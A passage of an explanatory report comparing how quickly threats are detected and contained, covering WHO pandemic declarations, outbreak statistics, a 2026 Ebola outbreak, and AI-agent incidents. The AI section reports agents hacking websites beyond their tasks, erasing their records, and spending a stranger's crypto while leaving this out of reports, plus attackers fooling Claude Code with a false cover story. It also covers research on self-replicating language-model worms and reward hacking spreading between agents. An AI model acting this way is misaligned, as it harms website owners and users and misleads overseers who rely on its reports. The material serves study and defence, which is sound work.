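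Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, led an inquiry that WHO's member states requested in May 2020. Its main report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), criticises the timing of the emergency declaration. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks, a committee of experts advises WHO's director-general. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, could not agree, and met again a week later. According to Medical Brief, the Panel thought WHO should have declared the emergency on 22 January.

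Those eight days mattered less than the following weeks. A declaration was the strongest warning the rules then allowed, but governments did not grasp that it was WHO's "loudest possible alarm", in the Panel's words (Cyprus Mail, *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics*, 2021). Many countries did little to prepare their hospitals and then competed for masks and medicines. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It praised China and several other Asia-Pacific countries for acting early, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist at Georgetown University, thought the report was weak because it blamed nobody in particular.

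The recognition lag for COVID-19 is hard to date because WHO can only advise governments, which may act much later. If WHO's formal declaration at the end of January 2020 counts as recognition, the lag was about a month. Treating lockdown as recognition instead suggests a lag of ten to twelve weeks for Italy and the UK, although both governments had taken milder measures earlier. The word "pandemic", which WHO adopted six weeks after the declaration, had no legal force under the international health rules then in place, yet many governments took it more seriously than the declaration.

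### The price of February

Arnold and colleagues' figures imply a doubling time of 3.6 days for England in March 2020. At that rate, an outbreak would double eight times in the 29 days of February, growing roughly 270-fold. Few countries had enough cases in early February for such steady growth, but the known total outside China grew nearly as fast. It rose from 98 when WHO declared the emergency to about 37,000 when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic 41 days later. This 380-fold increase, which came partly from wider testing, implies a doubling time of just under five days.

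Acting a month earlier would not have reduced cases by the same factor everywhere, because the effect depends on how people would have used the time. Arnold and colleagues simulated locking down England a week earlier and found about three-quarters fewer cases, but they assumed that the measures would have worked just as well then. People might have been less willing to stay at home before they had seen hospitals fill up. However, countries that used February to build up testing and contact tracing may have needed less severe measures later, and a simulation of an earlier lockdown leaves out that benefit.

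An earlier warning sometimes makes little difference. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* reconstructs the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which investigators discovered through samples from California and Mexico. More urgent testing might have brought the worldwide alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. But Easter travellers had already carried the virus across Mexico and the United States by then, so the study concludes that even the earliest possible alert would probably not have contained it.

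### Omicron: seventeen days to recognise a changed virus

The Omicron variant, which could infect many people who were immune to earlier variants, tested how fast institutions could recognise a change in a known threat. The earliest specimen known at the time dated from 9 November 2021. South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November, and WHO classed it as a variant of concern two days later. That was 17 days after the specimen date, half the time between the first doctors' reports of COVID-19 and the emergency declaration.

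South African laboratories were already sequencing virus samples, and a common test gave an odd result for Omicron that helped them find it. Nobody had to be convinced that a coronavirus could be dangerous, and the procedure for classifying a variant already existed.

The variant was faster still. In December, WHO reported that Omicron cases were doubling every 1.5 to 3 days where it was spreading locally. Even at the slower rate, cases grow about 50-fold in 17 days. By the time WHO named Omicron, it had turned up on several continents, and within weeks it was the main variant in many countries.

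Adapting a vaccine to Omicron took much longer. The UK was the first country to approve one, on 15 August 2022, 262 days after WHO classified Omicron as a variant of concern. The vaccine was designed for the first form of Omicron, which later forms had replaced by then, but it still gave useful protection.

Within days of South Africa's quick report, many governments banned flights from southern Africa, and South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for finding the variant. A country that expects such bans has a reason to delay reporting until it is sure.

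### What hundreds of outbreaks show

Famous outbreaks are a poor guide to the usual delay in detection, because people remember the ones that went badly. Two linked studies examined every outbreak in WHO's Disease Outbreak News that met their criteria, which excluded seasonal diseases and single cases, among others. Chan and colleagues (2010) covered 281 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to 347 outbreaks.

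Chan and colleagues found a median of 23 days from an outbreak's start to its discovery and 32 days to the first public report. In the longer series the medians were 20 and 32 days. Laboratory confirmation took 36 days and WHO's verification 49. The differences between groups are more revealing:

| Outbreaks | Median days to discovery | Median days to first public report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
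| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| South-East Asia | 13 | 15 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 |
| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 |

In the least democratic countries, people discovered outbreaks sooner than in the most democratic ones, but the public heard about them later. Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across all four groups of countries, and the estimates are uncertain. The difference may also reflect which diseases broke out where. Still, it fits their remark that public reporting depends on willingness to disclose an outbreak as well as ability to find it.

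Discovery became faster over the period. Before 2007 an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and afterwards none did. The revised International Health Regulations, which governments wrote in response to SARS, took effect in June 2007. After that date an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to come to light on any given day. (The study calls this an 84% reduction in delay, but if the daily chance stays constant through an outbreak, the typical delay falls by 46%.) However, the improvement was greatest when the researchers divided the period at 2005, two years before the rules applied, so much of it probably came from the alarm over SARS and the spread of online news, perhaps together with countries' preparations for the new rules. Time to the first public report did not change significantly.

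A later study, *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, selected 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 and found a similar pattern. Detection became faster and outbreaks ended sooner, but notification became slower. Detection depends heavily on clinics and laboratories, which money and training can improve, but notification also involves permission and politics.

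All these medians are probably too short because they leave out outbreaks that nobody detected, just as the figures for intruders' dwell time leave out undetected intrusions. Kluberg and colleagues think their method of estimating missing dates overstates the delays, but this cannot make up for the missing outbreaks.

### How many outbreaks meet the 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target (seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify, seven to respond) requires countries to record the date of each step. The largest recent set of these records comes from Thailand, where *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025. Among events with the necessary dates, 85% met the detection target, 73% the notification target and 83% the response target. Of the 827 events with complete dates, 410 (50%) met all three, close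 to the 52% expected if success at each step were independent of the others (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83).

Notification was the weakest step overall, although it requires little more than a message. Dangerous and emerging diseases took longer to detect, with a median of five days against less than one for all events. Once these diseases were detected, however, officials notified the authorities on time in 90% of cases and completed the response on time in 99%.

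*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports that 97 of 134 events in Liberia over the same eighteen months met the detection target. The median detection time was six days and the longest was 69. These figures exclude four more events, mainly because laboratories lacked supplies and confirmation took too long, so they omit some of the worst delays. In South Sudan, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, only two of the 25 outbreaks between 2013 and July 2023 had a complete set of dates recorded. After the country adopted the target, seven of nine outbreaks did.

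When a date was missing for one of the seven early actions, Bochner and colleagues used the latest date they had for the others, which can understate the response time but not overstate it. Most of the events in these studies are also outbreaks of familiar diseases such as measles, for which doctors already have a name, a test and a plan, so a new disease should take longer to detect than these figures suggest.

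### New rules after COVID-19

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for the countries that accepted them. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, called a pandemic emergency. The WHO director-general can now use the word "pandemic", which got governments' attention in March 2020, in a formal warning.

A separate Pandemic Agreement has moved more slowly. According to WHO, member states adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 emergency began. It is still not in force, because countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the benefits of studying them. They missed the first deadline, in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives a new deadline of May 2027.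 After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

The dispute is about the same incentive that Omicron exposed. Laboratories everywhere want virus samples and genetic data immediately, but countries where new diseases often appear want a guarantee that, if they share them, they will get some of the resulting tests, vaccines and medicines. Without that guarantee, countries that share quickly may face travel bans and be among the last to receive those products.

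### Ebola in 2026: two days to an emergency, seven months without control

The Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the best-known Ebola virus, tested the amended rules in 2026. It broke out in Ituri, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo with gold mines, armed conflict and more than 270,000 displaced people. No approved vaccine or specific treatment exists for it. The early dates are in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*:

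| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 0 | First known patient, a health worker, falls ill |
| 5 May | 11 | Reports of unexplained deaths in the town of Mongbwalu |
| 8 May | 14 | Official alert in the province |
| 14 May | 20 | The national laboratory in Kinshasa detects an Ebola-type virus |
| 15 May | 21 | Congo declares an outbreak, and Uganda confirms an imported case |
| 17 May | 23 | WHO declares an international emergency |
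| 23 May | 29 | Congo, Uganda and South Sudan hold a coordination meeting |

Local staff tested 20 samples for Ebola, but the test was made for the most common species, and all came back negative. Samples then had to travel across a very large country to Kinshasa before anyone could find the real cause. WHO (2026) also blamed health workers' low suspicion of Ebola, whose early symptoms resemble those of malaria. WHO described a "four-week detection gap", but the gap was under three weeks according to the dates it gave.

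The true gap was probably longer than either figure. By 20 May WHO thought the outbreak had started about two months earlier, according to Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026). That would make the detection lag about six weeks instead of 11 days. The outbreak's size supports the earlier date. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that Congo had 246 suspected cases when it announced the outbreak, five times as many as West Africa had at the same point in 2014. The West African epidemic went on to kill more than 11,000 people.

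Some critics blame the closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, in 2025. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure weakened outbreak detection around the world. That is plausible, but more aid workers alone would not have enabled the local test to detect a different virus. Think Global Health suggests that long-standing gaps in surveillance may have contributed, as well as the recent cuts.

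WHO declared an emergency two days after Congo announced the outbreak, faster than in any earlier large Ebola epidemic. (One WHO notice dates the decision to 16 May.) The same step took 138 days in 2014 and 350 days in the epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018. The director-general declared the emergency two days before the expert committee met, whereas in January 2020 he had waited for the committee to agree. He also considered the new, higher level of alert and decided that the outbreak did not qualify, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

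This speed did not bring the outbreak under control. Congo had confirmed 125 cases by 27 May and 550 by 7 June. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, 222 days after the first known patient fell ill, with transmission still high. Confirmed cases doubled about every five days in late May and early June, partly because laboratories were catching up, and about every 40 days on average after that. The response, or people's own caution, may therefore have greatly slowed the epidemic, but it had not ended.

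To end the outbreak, responders would have to find nearly everyone whom patients might have infected. WHO aims to follow up 95% of contacts, but in the autumn teams were reaching 79–84%. Fighting kept the teams out of some areas. In other areas people feared them, and on 21 May somebody set fire to two treatment tents at a hospital while six patients were receiving care.

Uganda faced the same virus and controlled it quickly. It had 20 confirmed cases by mid-July, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports no new ones after 16 July. Uganda had found its first case by testing a stored sample from a man who died in Kampala on 14 May, and within days it was screening travellers and following contacts. Its task was also much easier than Congo's, because its outbreak began with a few travellers in a country at peace. Congo may already have had 400 to 800 cases when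 WHO declared the emergency, according to modelling by Imperial College London.

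## Attacks and accidents involving AI agents, 2025–2026

Health authorities can usually name an outbreak's first known patient. Incidents involving AI agents seldom have such a clear beginning, and most of what is public about them comes from the companies involved or from journalists. Three have enough dates for a rough comparison:

| Incident | First known activity | Somebody notices | Detailed public account |
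|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | Unknown | Mid-September | 13 November |
| Theft from Binance, 2026 | June | Probably 29 October | By 3 November |
| OpenAI agents entering websites, 2026 | March | By September | Late September |

### Espionage with an AI agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that probably worked for the Chinese state was using the agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

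People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the work. In Anthropic's examples, the agent spent one to four hours finding a way into a network, and a person then reviewed the result in two to ten minutes. The agent spent another two to six hours collecting and sorting the data, followed by a review of up to twenty minutes, so the whole sequence would fit into half a day.

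Anthropic first announced that the agent had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is hundreds of times lower but still too fast for a human hacker.

Anthropic spent the ten days after detection working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, warning victims and contacting the authorities. Recognition and coordination therefore took at most ten days. Anthropic was faster than the group that fought Conficker because, like GitHub during the npm worms, it could act without asking anyone. But in ten days the attackers could have run at least twenty of those half-day sequences, one after another, on any account that Anthropic had not yet found.

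The detection lag is unknown because Anthropic gives no start date. MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues cyber attacks, dates the campaign to September 2025, but that may only be the month Anthropic noticed it. The attackers told Claude that they were testing security for legitimate companies. The lie worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, until their sustained activity exposed them.

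It is also unclear when the harm ends. Banning an account stops the agent but does not remove an intruder who has already stolen passwords, as agencies discovered when cleaning up after SolarWinds. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it. Anthropic told victims, authorities and some industry partners earlier, so the delay probably did them little harm. It may have mattered more to others, because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude and thought that attackers were probably using other companies' models in similar ways.

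### Binance: months inside, hours to steal

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion to thieves on 29 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the breach began in June. The breach grew through September and October, when the attackers reached the computers of people who develop the exchange's wallets. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools.

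If nobody noticed the intruders before the theft, the detection lag was 121 to 150 days, depending on when in June they got in. That is close to the 122-day median Mandiant found for espionage and for North Korean remote workers in 2025. The FBI has also blamed North Korea for the Binance theft.

*Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours and that $2.85 billion was blocked. The Straits Times describes a theft that took minutes. Both accounts can be right if most of the money left at the start. If the withdrawals were spread evenly over four hours, the thieves took about $1.6 billion an hour, less than half the rate at which customers withdrew money from Silicon Valley Bank. An exchange can normally stop its own withdrawals without anyone else's consent, so four hours looks like a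 slow response, as 45 minutes did at Knight Capital. A preset limit on total withdrawals might have stopped the theft sooner.

It is doubtful whether this counts as an attack by AI, because the tool that helped the attackers reach the wallet systems belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The case is better evidence of how long skilled intruders can stay hidden than of how fast an AI agent can attack. It also suggests that when a company gives an AI tool wide access to its systems, anyone who takes over the tool gets the same access.

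### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In the third set of incidents, OpenAI agents were doing ordinary jobs, such as fetching public data, when some of them tried to break into the websites that held the data, without direction from a human attacker. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported these findings by the research group Transluce on 24 September 2026. By then, Australia had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public government information. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described further undisclosed attacks, including one on the University of New Mexico, and evidence that some agents had still been active in the preceding weeks.

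Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, started its own investigation after those reports and found within days that the agents had taken data from 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the records the company studied ran from March to 20 September and that most of the data was public.

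The agents' activity therefore went on for about six months before outsiders described it in detail, although OpenAI may have noticed some of it earlier. The evidence was not especially hard to find. Asymmetric needed a few days, after others had told it what to look for, whereas FireEye's investigators needed thousands of hours to trace their intruder to SolarWinds. Most of the delay seems to have occurred because nobody was looking, since people who ask an agent for public data and receive it have little reason to check how the agent got it.

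Some agents also left misleading accounts of what they had done. Asymmetric found evidence that the agents had used unusual methods to erase records of their activity. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another case on 16 October, in which a model ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Test cryptocurrency normally has no market value, so the loss was trivial, but the omission removed the easiest way for a user to notice the spending.

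These incidents fall well short of loss of control in the strict sense, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. OpenAI's largest models run in data centres, and the company could presumably have stopped them once it knew what they were doing. It is less clear when the behaviour ended, because journalists were still reporting new cases in October that may have happened months earlier.

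### What incident counts leave out

The published totals from incident collections are of little help on such delays, though these collections ought to be the best source. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which gathers reports of AI systems that ignored instructions, lied, escaped their users' control or acted harmfully. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the count at more than 300 for July 2026, nearly double the June figure.

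A monthly total of reports doesn't show how long each incident went unnoticed. Calculating that lag would require the dates when each incident began and when somebody noticed it, which the 7-1-7 records include for outbreaks. The total also doesn't show why reports doubled in a month. AI agents may have misbehaved more often, more people may have been using them, or users may have become more willing to report what they saw. The category is also very broad, and includes both a chatbot that lies to its user and an agent that breaks into a government website.

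Companies' own reports have dates but tend to collect cases over long periods. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The oldest activity was about nine months old when the report appeared, though Anthropic may have told victims and other companies about particular cases sooner.

### Laboratory tests: a worm that plans its own attacks

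Experiments measure speed much better, though their conditions are easier than the real world in some ways and harder in others. The first experiments tested whether an AI system could copy itself at all. At Fudan University in China in 2025, 11 of the 32 AI systems tested did so without human help. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that such tests did not require a system to break into other machines and spread through a varied network.

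Researchers led from the University of Toronto built a worm around an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run, and released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry each carried a fixed method of attack, but the Toronto worm examined each machine, generated an attack for it, and could try something else if that attack failed. No person intervened after the experiment started.

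Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some runs reached seven generations of copies. The average run reached about five, or roughly one every day and a half.

This worm added only about three machines a day, whereas Code Red infected more than 2,000 a minute at its peak. The new worm's early growth was linear, not exponential, so a doubling time would be misleading. However, a network of 33 machines leaves little room for exponential growth to appear, so the result does not show how such a worm would grow on the Internet.

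Even this speed could be too fast for an ordinary company. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, twice as long as the worm needed to take over most of the network. A company would probably notice the Toronto worm sooner than it would notice a spy, though, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

The researchers had made the network easier to attack than most real ones. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and the network had no security software to stop the worm. All copies of the worm used a language model running on a shared pool of powerful processors, so the worm may have spread faster than it would for an attacker with only one suitable machine. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. However, the model was a small one from 2025. Only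 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, mostly because it made coding mistakes, and newer models write code better.

Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about the flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This smaller result may be the most important one for response times. Before Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry, owners had weeks or months to install a patch, and many still failed to. A worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would remove most of that time. Patching one flaw would not stop it either, because it could look for another.

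Guan and colleagues checked each machine directly instead of relying on the worm's records of its progress, because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code. Investigators of a real incident would have to do the same across machines with many different owners.

### Small models on cheap devices

Their size makes large AI models poorly suited to worms. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would probably attract attention (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). The Slammer worm fitted into 404 bytes, and even 100 gigabytes is about 250 million times as much.

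Smaller models reduce this obstacle. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether such models could spread across household devices. A model with nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and that it worked, though slowly.

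To test how well an AI worm could spread, the researchers planted one on one of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

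Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread, had used their own testing software to start them and had left the target devices without passwords. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. He is right that it did not test whether the programs could break into devices. The Toronto experiment did, but with planted weaknesses and a model that needs an expensive processor. Neither experiment had a small model break into protected household devices and run on them, which a worm of this kind would have to do.

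Zhou and Freeman expect it to spread slowly, with the number of devices doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, it would grow from one to about a million in two months, after 20 doublings. Defenders would have far more time than they had against Slammer, but the group that fought Conficker took 83 days just to announce itself.

Defenders would also have no central point at which to stop the attack, because no company could switch off an open-weight model running on the infected devices themselves. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts in 2025 because the attackers were using its model on its computers, and the registries could block Conficker's domain names. Here, the owners would have to clean or replace their devices one by one. That part of the Conficker response failed completely, and few people know how to update a television box.

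### Cheating that spreads between agents

Misbehaviour can also spread between agents that nobody has hacked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents.

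In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating.

To measure how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. At that rate, the share doubles about every two rounds, and AI agents can complete a round very quickly.

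The planted cheater was probably not the source of most of the early cases. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents that Vaid was observing, so few of the first 11% to cheat can have seen its code. Vaid found another cause in a separate experiment, where some agents cheated after seeing honest teammates' code fail. The later pattern does look like contagion. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents without a cheating neighbour.

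Detecting cheating was not enough to stop it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Warnings worked better, especially when they came early. When a team had one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced that to 12, and a second message reduced it to two. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. An organisation that runs many agents would therefore benefit greatly from warning them before its automatic checks approve the first bad piece of work.

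Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Restarting agents may therefore be an easy way to limit the spread of this kind of cheating. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often cheating starts by itself in ordinary use.

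### How fast the attackers improve

All these measurements will soon be out of date because the models keep changing. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that its evaluations showed AI's abilities in cyber security doubling in six months. More recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, suggest progress has remained very fast.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well protected, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2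 Astra run cost $168.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company with alert staff would be harder to attack. But models progressed from the easiest of these networks to the hardest in about eight months. GitHub took roughly as long after the first npm worm to let package owners require human approval of new versions. By the time a rule that slow takes effect, attackers will be much more capable than the ones it was written for.

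Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign. This can shorten the time needed to understand an attack, but it does less to shorten the months before anyone suspects one, unless defenders use the models to search for intruders continuously.

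## The cases compared

The lags in these cases range from zero, for a preset trading halt, to the 29 months between the first step of the XZ attack and its discovery. A fair comparison has to separate noisy threats, which cause visible trouble as they spread, from hidden ones, whose makers try to escape notice.

### The lags side by side

In the table, a question mark means the dates are weak or conflict. A dash means the measure does not apply or no date exists. Most ranges reflect a choice between two possible start or end events.

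| Threat | Doubling time | Detection lag | Recognition lag | Coordination lag | Containment lag | Adaptation time | What ended or limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Noisy threats* | | | | | | | |
| Morris, 1988 | — | Under 3 hours | 7 hours | 6 hours | 36 hours | — | Shared repairs |
| Code Red, 2001 | 26–37 minutes | Up to 1 day | Up to 1 day | None in time | — | — | The worm's own clock |
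| Slammer, 2003 | 6–8.5 seconds | Minutes? | Under 1 hour | Under 1 hour? | Too late | — | It ran out of targets |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | 1.5–3 hours? | Under 1 day | 1–38 days | 36–73 days | 8–9 days for its orders, never for infections | 4 days to several weeks? | Blocked domain names |
| WannaCry in the NHS, 2017 | — | 2–4 hours | 3–5 hours | 3 hours | 7 days | — | One registered domain name |
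| npm worm, September 2025 | — | About 1 day | Under 1 hour? | Hours? | Hours? | 63 days? | GitHub removed packages |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | — | Same day | 7–14 months | 23 days? | Weeks? | Days | Guarantees, lending and rate cuts |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | — | Short? | 16 months | 2–4 days | 1–50 days | 1 day | Guarantee and emergency lending |
| Flash crash (futures), 2010 | — | 0 | 0 | 0 | Seconds | — | Preset pause |
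| SARS, 2002–03 | — | Up to 87 days | 29 days | Days? | 115 days | — | Isolation and contact tracing |
| COVID-19 | 3.6–5 days | 4–8 weeks? | 34–87 days | No clear date | Not contained | — | Lockdowns, then vaccines |
| Bundibugyo virus, 2026 | About 5 days? | 11 days to 6 weeks | 10–12 days | 6–8 days | Not contained by day 222 | — | Slower spread since June |
| *Hidden threats* | | | | | | | |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | — | 9–22 months or more | 2–3 weeks | 1 day | Over 13 months | — | Emergency order, seized domain |
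| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | — | 33 days to 29 months | Under 2 days | Under 2 days | Days? | 5 days | Return to an older version |
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | — | Unknown | Up to 10 days | Up to 10 days | Unclear | — | Banned accounts |
| Binance, 2026 | — | 121–150 days? | — | — | Nearly 4 hours? | — | Some withdrawals blocked |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | — | Up to 6 months? | — | — | Unclear | — | Unclear |

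For noisy threats, detection took from zero to 87 days, recognition from zero to 16 months, and coordination from zero to 73 days. Containment took seconds in the fastest case and has not yet been achieved in at least one other. For hidden threats with usable dates, detection took from 33 days to 29 months, but recognition and coordination together then took at most about three weeks.

Hidden threats may get a quick response because the person who finds one has usually had to work out what it does. FireEye and Andres Freund could give others a finished explanation, but nobody could do that for the banks in August 2007.

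Recognition took longer than coordination in both banking crises and in the SolarWinds case, and probably in the SARS outbreak. Conficker is the main exception, but if recognition dates from version B, the two took about equally long.

### Growth and adaptation during the delay

Only three cases have rough figures for both the coordination lag and the doubling time. The Conficker group set up its mailing list 68 days after the worm appeared. If infections doubled every three hours, that is 544 doubling times. Counting strictly from recognition to the Atlanta meeting, the lag is between 288 and 1,168 doubling times, depending on the dates and the doubling time used. The worm did not double that many times, because it would have run out of machines to infect within days.

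Filters against the Slammer worm arrived up to an hour after the outbreak began, a delay of 420 to 600 doubling times. The equivalent delay for the Bundibugyo virus was between one and two doubling times.

These ratios do not predict the outcomes. The Conficker group had some success despite a very high ratio, the filters against Slammer did nothing to limit its spread, and the Bundibugyo epidemic continued despite the lowest ratio of the three. When the ratio is high, joint action will come too late to stop the early spread, but people may still limit the harm in another way.

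Adaptation times are even scarcer. Conficker's author began adapting the worm before the working group existed. Version A relied on a file on an outside website to work out where computers were. When the file moved, the worm had more trouble spreading, so version B carried its own copy. The Rendon Group notes that version B used an encryption method that researchers had published on 15 October 2008, only 75 days before B appeared. The author was evidently following the defenders' work closely. The defenders took almost as long as those 75 days to organise themselves.

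### When late coordination works

Conficker suggests that late coordination succeeds only when it acts on something that changes more slowly than the threat spreads. The working group was far too late to stop the infections, but it could still block the worm's command channel, which changed much more slowly.

The earlier worms fit this rule. Filters could not catch Slammer or the first wave of Code Red. Code Red was programmed to pause for twelve days after that wave, and owners' repairs during the pause probably explain why the second wave was smaller.

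Accepting more infections would have gained the defenders little time. CAIDA calculated that to keep a worm like Code Red to 1% of vulnerable machines, defenders had to react within about 20 minutes if they blocked infected addresses, or two hours if they filtered content. Allowing 10% raised those limits to 25 minutes and three hours.

WannaCry seems to fit the rule, even though registering the domain name stopped the spread itself within hours. Every copy used the same name, and the author could change it only by releasing a new worm, which was slower than the spread. But people can find a slow part in almost any threat after they have beaten it, so the rule is useful only if defenders can identify that part beforehand, as they did when they decoded Conficker's list of domain names.

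The slow part must also be something the threat still needs. Within days, defenders took over the domain name used to control the Sunburst malware, but the SolarWinds intruders were already using stolen passwords.

SARS breaks the rule. The global alert came 116 days after the first known case, and isolating patients acted directly on the spread. It worked because it reduced the number of people each patient infected to below one. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and each now infects 0.3 others on average. They infect 300 people, who infect 90, who infect 27, and the outbreak ends after about 430 further cases. If *N* people are ill and each infects *R* others, with *R* below one, the number of further cases is

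*N* × *R*/(1 − *R*)

A later start increases *N*, and with it the number of victims, but the outbreak still ends. A late response works only if there are potential victims left to protect, and Slammer had infected nearly every vulnerable machine before the filters went up.

COVID-19 lockdowns also reduced transmission after a late start, but they did so much harm that no country could sustain them for long. In the Congo outbreak, the three countries met to coordinate about a week after the outbreak was recognised, but their quick agreement did not help response teams reach enough of the patients' contacts.

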